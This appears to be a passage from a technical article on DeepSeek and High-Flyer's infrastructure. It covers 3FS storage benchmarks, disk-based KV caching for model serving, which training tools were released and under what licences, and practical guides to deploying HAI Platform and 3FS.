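| KV-cache reads | Not given | One 400 Gbps card each | Peak of 40 GiB/s per client |

In the first test, each storage node delivered about 37.5 GiB/s, or about 81% of the 46.6 GiB/s (50 GB/s) that its two network cards can carry. Each SSD supplied only 2.5 GB/s, about a third of what its PCIe link can carry, and the clients' network cards ran at less than 60% of their limit, so the storage nodes' network cards were the most likely bottleneck. That's a strong result for a system built to get the most out of its hardware. However, the test used large blocks, which are the easiest kind of read, and it didn't measure how fast 3FS delivers small,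 scattered samples.

An and colleagues had earlier reported 8 TB/s from a cluster with the same number of storage nodes. The later result of 6.6 TiB/s equals 7.3 TB/s, so it is only about 9% lower. The training jobs that ran during the later test probably explain some of the gap, because they used the same network and may have been reading from 3FS too. An and colleagues don't describe their test set-up, so their figure may come from a quieter cluster or a short peak.

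Tom's Hardware compared 3FS's 7.3 TB/s with 1.1 TB/s for Ceph, a widely used open-source storage system. But the Ceph cluster was smaller, with 68 nodes, each with half the network capacity of a 3FS node. Ceph used about 65% of its total network capacity, compared with 81% for 3FS. Most of the nearly sevenfold gap comes from the difference in total network capacity.

The sorting test used smallpond, DeepSeek's data-processing framework, which runs on top of 3FS. Smallpond divided the data into 8,192 partitions by the first bits of each sort key, then sorted each partition separately. Both stages read from 3FS and wrote back to it, for a total of about 221 TiB read and 221 TiB written. Over the half-hour run, each compute node averaged about 2.5 GiB/s in each direction, roughly a tenth of what its network card can carry. The test shows that 3FS can support a large data-processing job, but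 it is a poor measure of the file system's top speed, because much of the time probably went on computation or on waiting for the slowest tasks.

The KV-cache figure comes from clients serving language models. Its peak of 40 GiB/s is 86% of what a 400 Gbps network card can carry, and the average was lower.

### From training data to conversations

High-Flyer built 3FS for training, but its fast reads of large amounts of scattered data turned out to suit language-model services too. Each new question in a conversation is sent to the model with the whole earlier exchange, so storing the KV cache avoids a lot of repeated computation. DeepSeek's storage layer for these caches, 3FS-KV, also offers message queues and object storage.

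DeepSeek introduced the feature to its paying users on 2 August 2024. It cut the price of input found in the cache from $0.14 to $0.014 per million tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). For a 128,000-token prompt that mostly repeated earlier text, the wait for the first word of the answer fell from 13 seconds to half a second. The cache stores text in units of 64 tokens and works only when a new request begins exactly like an old one. If a passage reappears in the middle of a different prompt, its stored keys and values can't be reused, because they depend on all the text before it.

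An and colleagues say disk caching cut the cost of serving language models by "an order of magnitude". That matches the price cut for repeated input, but a service still has to process new input and generate every answer. DeepSeek estimated that users saved more than 50% on average. If that refers to their spending on input, a little over half of their input tokens came from the cache.

Storing the cache on disk was practical partly because multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, compresses the keys and values and so makes the cache much smaller. Other companies had kept such caches in main memory, which is faster but costs far more per gigabyte. That cost is also why 3FS still had no memory cache when DeepSeek began using it for conversations. A memory cache would help because parts of a conversation, unlike training samples, are often read again within minutes,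 but it would have to be very large.

AI agents increased the demand on storage. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at DeepSeek, recorded agents that went through an average of 157 rounds per task, reading tool output and deciding what to do next. A typical round reused about 32,700 tokens of context and added only 429, so almost 99% of the input was already in the cache. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the system had to load about 22 GB of cache for every quadrillion operations. A 400 Gbps storage card carries 50 GB/s, enough to support about 2.3 quadrillion operations per second. That is slightly more than the rated 16-bit speed of two H800 GPUs, but each node had eight GPUs of the same generation.

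3FS could use that card's full bandwidth, so a faster file system would not have helped. DeepSeek's service processes prompts on some nodes and generates answers on others. Only the nodes that processed prompts loaded caches from storage, so the storage cards on the answering nodes were mostly idle. In DualPath, the answering nodes also load part of the cache and pass it on over the network that connects the GPUs. This made batch jobs up to 1.87 times as fast and let the live service handle an average of 1.96 times as much work within the same limits on response time. Configurations with the same total storage bandwidth performed about equally well, which is good evidence that storage bandwidth was the main constraint.

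Unlike Fire-Flyer 2, DualPath's cluster has separate networks for storage and computation. But cache traffic now crosses the computation network too, so Wu and colleagues brought back Fire-Flyer 2's method of assigning different kinds of traffic to different queues. They reserved about 99% of the bandwidth for the model's own messages when these compete with cache traffic.

The models in *DeepSeek-V4* keep compressed cache entries for the whole text and uncompressed ones for a short window of recent tokens. Saving the uncompressed entries for every position would avoid all recomputation, but SSDs would then write large amounts of data that is almost never read. To store less, the system can save these entries at intervals or not at all, and recompute whatever is missing.

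These windows also changed what counts as a match. DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide for programmers, says that a request must now begin with a complete stored unit. The service saves units at the end of each user input and each answer, and at fixed intervals in long texts. If two requests share only an opening, whether they come from the same user or different users, the system must detect the overlap before saving it. Someone who asks three different questions about the same financial report may therefore pay full price for the first two and get the discount only on the third.

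In V4, the uncompressed entries took up nearly half of the stored cache, although they were useful only for minutes during an active conversation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that no longer keeps them in long-term storage and shrinks the other entries to a quarter of their previous size, reducing the stored cache to one-eighth overall. DeepSeek now keeps the remaining entries for at least 72 hours, whereas in 2024 it typically deleted unused ones after a few hours to a few days.

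## What was released, in what form, and what it takes to run it

High-Flyer and DeepSeek published the source code of some tools, offered others as packages or through a hosted service, and only described HAI-LLM.

| Tool | Publisher | Date | License | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hfai | High-Flyer | 26 April 2022 | – | Hosted access, on application |
| FFRecord | High-Flyer AI | In use by April 2022 | Not confirmed | Source code |
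| HFReduce | High-Flyer | By December 2022 | Not confirmed | Installable package |
| HaiScale | High-Flyer | 6 December 2022 | Not confirmed | Installable package |
| HAI Platform | High-Flyer AI | 2023 | LGPL | Source code |
| HAI-LLM | High-Flyer | 27 June 2023 | – | Description only |
| 3FS | DeepSeek | 28 February 2025 | MIT | Source code |
| smallpond | DeepSeek | 28 February 2025 | Not confirmed | Source code |

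The MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The LGPL (GNU Lesser General Public License) also allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code under the same terms. A company that changes HAI Platform only for its own cluster doesn't have to publish its changes.

### Hosted access and packages

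Outsiders first used these tools on High-Flyer's own machines. From April 2022 they could apply to hfai, and High-Flyer gave successful applicants an account and a share of Fire-Flyer 2. They connected through a VPN and worked in a web browser. By December, according to High-Flyer's overview of the toolkit, hfai had commands for copying a user's code to the cluster, uploading datasets, submitting jobs and recreating the user's Python environment there. Users who needed more than Python packages could build a container image, which bundles a program with the system software it requires. They could use HFReduce on the hardware it was designed for, but only while High-Flyer kept the service open to them.

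HFReduce and HaiScale were also available to people with their own servers. 小杞 gives the commands for installing both with pip, Python's standard installer. The packages came from High-Flyer's own server rather than the public catalog pip normally uses, and the commands set pip to accept that server even without a valid security certificate. HFReduce also needed a system library for controlling which part of a server's memory a program uses and another for RDMA, so it was of little use on machines with ordinary network cards.

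High-Flyer probably never published the source code of HFReduce, HaiScale or HAI-LLM. 小杞 uses the term "open source" only for the example model used in the HaiScale tests. The six most popular of High-Flyer AI's 31 public GitHub repositories include HAI Platform, FFRecord and a collection of example models, but none of these three tools. The sixth, a small add-on for programming notebooks, has only 86 stars (users' bookmarks), and HAI-LLM, the framework behind DeepSeek's models, would almost certainly have more if it were public. An and colleagues describe HFReduce and HaiScale in detail but link to source code only for HAI Platform.

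An obscure repository could still exist. People who installed HaiScale may have been able to read some of its code, since Python packages usually contain readable files, but without a license they had no clear right to modify or redistribute it.

### Running HAI Platform

The scheduler is the only one of the four main training tools that outsiders can install from source. *HAI Platform*, High-Flyer's introductory page for the project, lists two requirements: storage that all the servers share and a cluster managed by Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for running containers on many servers. The storage can be NFS, Ceph or Weka, so users don't need 3FS. RDMA is recommended but optional.

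An administrator builds or downloads an image that contains the scheduler, its two databases and a web interface. The administrator then fills in a configuration file with the storage paths, the users, and the nodes for training and for interactive notebooks. One command starts the platform, and users submit jobs from the command line.

Two things make adoption harder than this suggests. The ready-made image for training jobs contains software from July 2022, so most users would have to build a newer one. More importantly, users' training programs must respond to the scheduler's signal to suspend, or all work since the last checkpoint is lost. That requirement is reasonable in a company where everyone uses the same scheduler, but harder to meet in a university where researchers run code from many sources.

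### From the fund to DeepSeek

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems* says DeepSeek has used 3FS since at least 2019, four years before the company was founded. A Hacker News commenter, citing a post on High-Flyer's blog, says 3FS was designed in 2019. A 2019 date is more plausible for the design than for use, because High-Flyer's first cluster began operating in 2020.

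The GitHub account that hosts a tool is a poor guide to who wrote it. DeepSeek released 3FS on its own account in February 2025, while HAI Platform and FFRecord stayed on HFAiLab's. But An and colleagues, who published as DeepSeek in August 2024, thank people at both DeepSeek and High-Flyer for four years of work on the cluster, so much of that work took place before DeepSeek was founded.

The release came on the fifth day of Open Source Week. DeepSeek (2025) had promised five repositories, one a day from 24 February, and published eight:

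- FlashMLA, which speeds up the attention calculation on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation after the A100
- DeepEP, which carries tokens to and from experts on different GPUs
- DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers
- DualPipe, the pipeline schedule from DeepSeek-V3
- EPLB, which balances the load between experts
- recorded timings that show how V3 overlaps computation with communication
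- 3FS
- smallpond

A sixth day brought a description of the system that serves DeepSeek's models to users, without its code.

Only one of the eight, 3FS, clearly comes from High-Flyer's earlier work. Smallpond runs on 3FS but may be more recent. DeepSeek wrote the others for mixture-of-experts models and newer GPUs, so they are of limited use to anyone copying Fire-Flyer 2. DualPipe and DeepEP still give outsiders working code for two of the hardest parts of training a model like V3. The framework that combines such parts into a complete training program remains private.

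### Why DeepSeek kept its inference engine private

DeepSeek has never explained why it didn't release HAI-LLM, but it has explained a similar decision about its inference engine, the program that runs a trained model to answer users' requests. In *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, published in April 2025, DeepSeek gave three reasons for not releasing the whole engine:

- **Diverged code.** The engine began as a copy of vLLM, an open-source inference engine. More than a year of changes for DeepSeek's own models had made it hard to adapt to other uses.
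- **Internal dependencies.** It relied on DeepSeek's own infrastructure, including its cluster management tools, and needed major changes to run elsewhere.
- **Too few maintainers.** DeepSeek described itself as a small research team that couldn't look after another large open-source project.

DeepSeek promised instead to turn reusable parts into separate libraries and to contribute its improvements to existing projects. This is probably more helpful for most users, because improvements to vLLM reach them in software they already run.

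But many people would expect more than a partial release from a company that began Open Source Week by promising "full transparency". Each library may be open source in the usual sense, but outsiders can't rebuild the whole service or check how much each part contributes to its speed. DeepSeek's reasons explain why it didn't want to support the engine, but they are less convincing as reasons to keep the code private, because a company can publish code without promising to maintain it, and engineers can learn from a program they can't run. Competition may also have been a reason. DeepSeek had just put the theoretical profit on its online service at 545% of its costs, and the engine would have helped rivals offer the same models more cheaply.

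The argument about maintenance also applies fully to HAI-LLM, especially since people who train large models can already use Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Diverged code is a weaker reason, because DeepSeek says its training framework relies on PyTorch, which suggests that HAI-LLM uses a public library rather than being an altered copy of someone else's program. It still likely contains a lot of code specific to DeepSeek's models.

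The internal dependencies were probably a serious obstacle in 2023, when HAI-LLM ran on a cluster with its own scheduler and file system. Both are now public, so outsiders could in principle reproduce more of that environment. This weakens the case for withholding HAI-LLM, though few organizations would want to install a new scheduler and file system just to try a training framework.

### Setting up 3FS

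3FS is much harder to run than to obtain because it needs several servers with fast SSDs and a network that supports RDMA. RepoPilot's *deepseek-ai/3FS* (2026), an automated summary of the project, warns that 3FS will perform poorly or fail on standard Ethernet.

DeepSeek provides instructions for building 3FS on Ubuntu and three Chinese Linux distributions: openEuler, OpenCloudOS and TencentOS. Users also need FoundationDB 7.1 or newer for metadata and version 3.16.1 or newer of the FUSE library. Parts of 3FS are written in Rust. DeepSeek lists Rust 1.75 as the minimum and recommends 1.85, but RepoPilot found 1.85 listed as the minimum in the project's own settings, so 1.85 is the safer choice.

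CSDN's *DeepSeek 3FS部署最佳实践* ("Best practices for deploying DeepSeek 3FS") describes an installation on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. The order matters because most of the services depend on earlier ones:

1. Compile 3FS on one machine and make a disk image of it to copy to the others.
2. Start FoundationDB, and ClickHouse, a database for performance measurements.
3. Start the monitoring service and install the administration tool on every node.
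4. Initialize the cluster and start the cluster manager.
5. Start the metadata service, which needs both FoundationDB and the manager.
6. Format the SSDs on each storage node, raise Linux's limit on simultaneous disk requests and start the storage service.
7. Create an administrator account, generate the table of chains, create the storage targets and upload the table to the manager.
8. Mount the file system on the client machines.

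The C++ function that 3FS uses to shuffle lists gives different results with different compiler versions. Programs built with version 10 of the g++ compiler may therefore be incompatible with those built with version 11 or later, probably because they would look for the same chunk on different chains. DeepSeek now requires administrators to choose one of the two shuffle methods when they compile 3FS and to keep it for the life of the cluster. The build command in CSDN's guide lacks this setting, so anyone who follows the guide should take the command from DeepSeek's current instructions.

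Administrators also decide how many copies of each chunk to keep. Fire-Flyer 2 keeps two, while CSDN's installation keeps three, which survives more failures but leaves only a third of the raw space usable. The guide's setup uses 1 MiB chunks, spreads each file over 16 chains, and runs FoundationDB on one machine in a mode intended for testing. A production system needs to run FoundationDB on several machines, because it stores the metadata that 3FS uses to tell which chunks belong to which file.

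Most of the errors that CSDN's guide covers involve the network. If the cluster manager reports that routing information isn't ready, the service that configures the InfiniBand network may not be running. If an RDMA connection fails, the network driver may need reinstalling. On servers with several network cards, 3FS may use the wrong ones unless the administrator lists the right ones in the configuration files.

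The guide describes five storage nodes with eight SSDs each, but its command for generating the table of chains covers four nodes with four SSDs each. A reader who copied the command would set up at most 16 of the 40 drives. CSDN also lists ZooKeeper or etcd, two programs that help servers agree on which of them is in charge, among the software to install, but never installs either. According to Kunpeng, Huawei's server-processor business, the cluster managers use FoundationDB for this, which would make both programs unnecessary.

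### Tests and ports by other companies

When 3FS came out, *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System* noted that the available benchmarks didn't compare it with other distributed file systems or with a single machine. The most useful outside figures come from a Chinese consumer finance company. *How 3FS Revolutionizes AI Storage with High‑Throughput Distributed Filesystem*, by the Instant Consumer Technology Team, reports a test on four storage servers and four clients. Each server had one 100 Gbps RDMA card, and each storage server had eight 3.84 TiB SSDs. With three copies of the data, the cluster had about 41 TiB of usable space.

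| Test with one client | Result | Share of the client's network card |
|---|---|---|
| Random reads of 4 MiB | 9.5 GB/s | 76% |
| Writes | 3.3 GB/s | 26% |
| Random reads of 4 KiB | About 117,000 per second (0.48 GB/s) | 4% |

The large-read result is good, though the team overstates it by saying that it saturates the link. The test used the simpler FUSE client and reached three-quarters of the card's capacity, so USRBIO, the interface that avoids the kernel, could make large reads at most about 30% faster. Small reads have far more room for improvement. The test kept 128 of them in progress at once, so each took about 1.1 milliseconds on average, many times longer than an SSD typically needs. Most of that time was probably spent communicating over the network and passing through FUSE. A company whose programs read small samples one at a time would gain much more from rewriting its data loader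 than from buying faster drives.

Writing was slower, but the network probably wasn't the cause. Three copies of 3.3 GB/s come to about 10 GB/s, while the four storage servers could receive 50 GB/s. FUSE or the delay of passing each write along a chain of three servers is a more likely cause. The team reports that total bandwidth grew in proportion to the number of clients, but gives no figures. The read test used less than 7 GB of files, so it wouldn't reveal problems that appear only when the drives are nearly full.

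The team connected 3FS to Kubernetes and combined it with cheaper object storage. The team says moving 90% of the data to object storage cut total storage costs by more than half. This arrangement suits a company that trains on a small part of its data at a time, because the company must copy older data back to 3FS to get the same speed.

Several large Chinese technology companies have made 3FS easier to install. Kunpeng's guide covers servers with Arm processors, rather than the Intel and AMD chips in most data centers, but limits 3FS to reading batches of training samples. Alibaba Cloud's modified copy of 3FS adds container images and instructions for setting up a test cluster on Kubernetes in ten minutes. DeepSeek's own instructions now point to ready-made build environments for TencentOS and OpenCloudOS. These efforts are good evidence that cloud and hardware suppliers are interested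 in 3FS, but weaker evidence that their customers use it heavily. The finance company's test cluster had 32 SSDs, compared with 2,880 in Fire-Flyer 2.

The project was still active in May 2026, when RepoPilot counted at least 38 contributors and found a change two days old. The busiest contributor made 36% of recent changes. The latest fixes corrected how a storage server catches up after missing changes to a file's length, and made sure that each new version of the table of chains has a higher number than the last. Errors in either area could affect stored data, so anyone running a copy from 2025 has good reason to update. RepoPilot rates the project as safe to depend on, but it didn't run the software and bases the rating on signs such as recent changes, a license and the presence of tests.

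Updating 3FS won't bring all of DeepSeek's later storage improvements. DualPath, for example, changes how the inference engine loads its caches and leaves the file system largely unchanged, so 3FS users would have to build something similar into their own inference engines.
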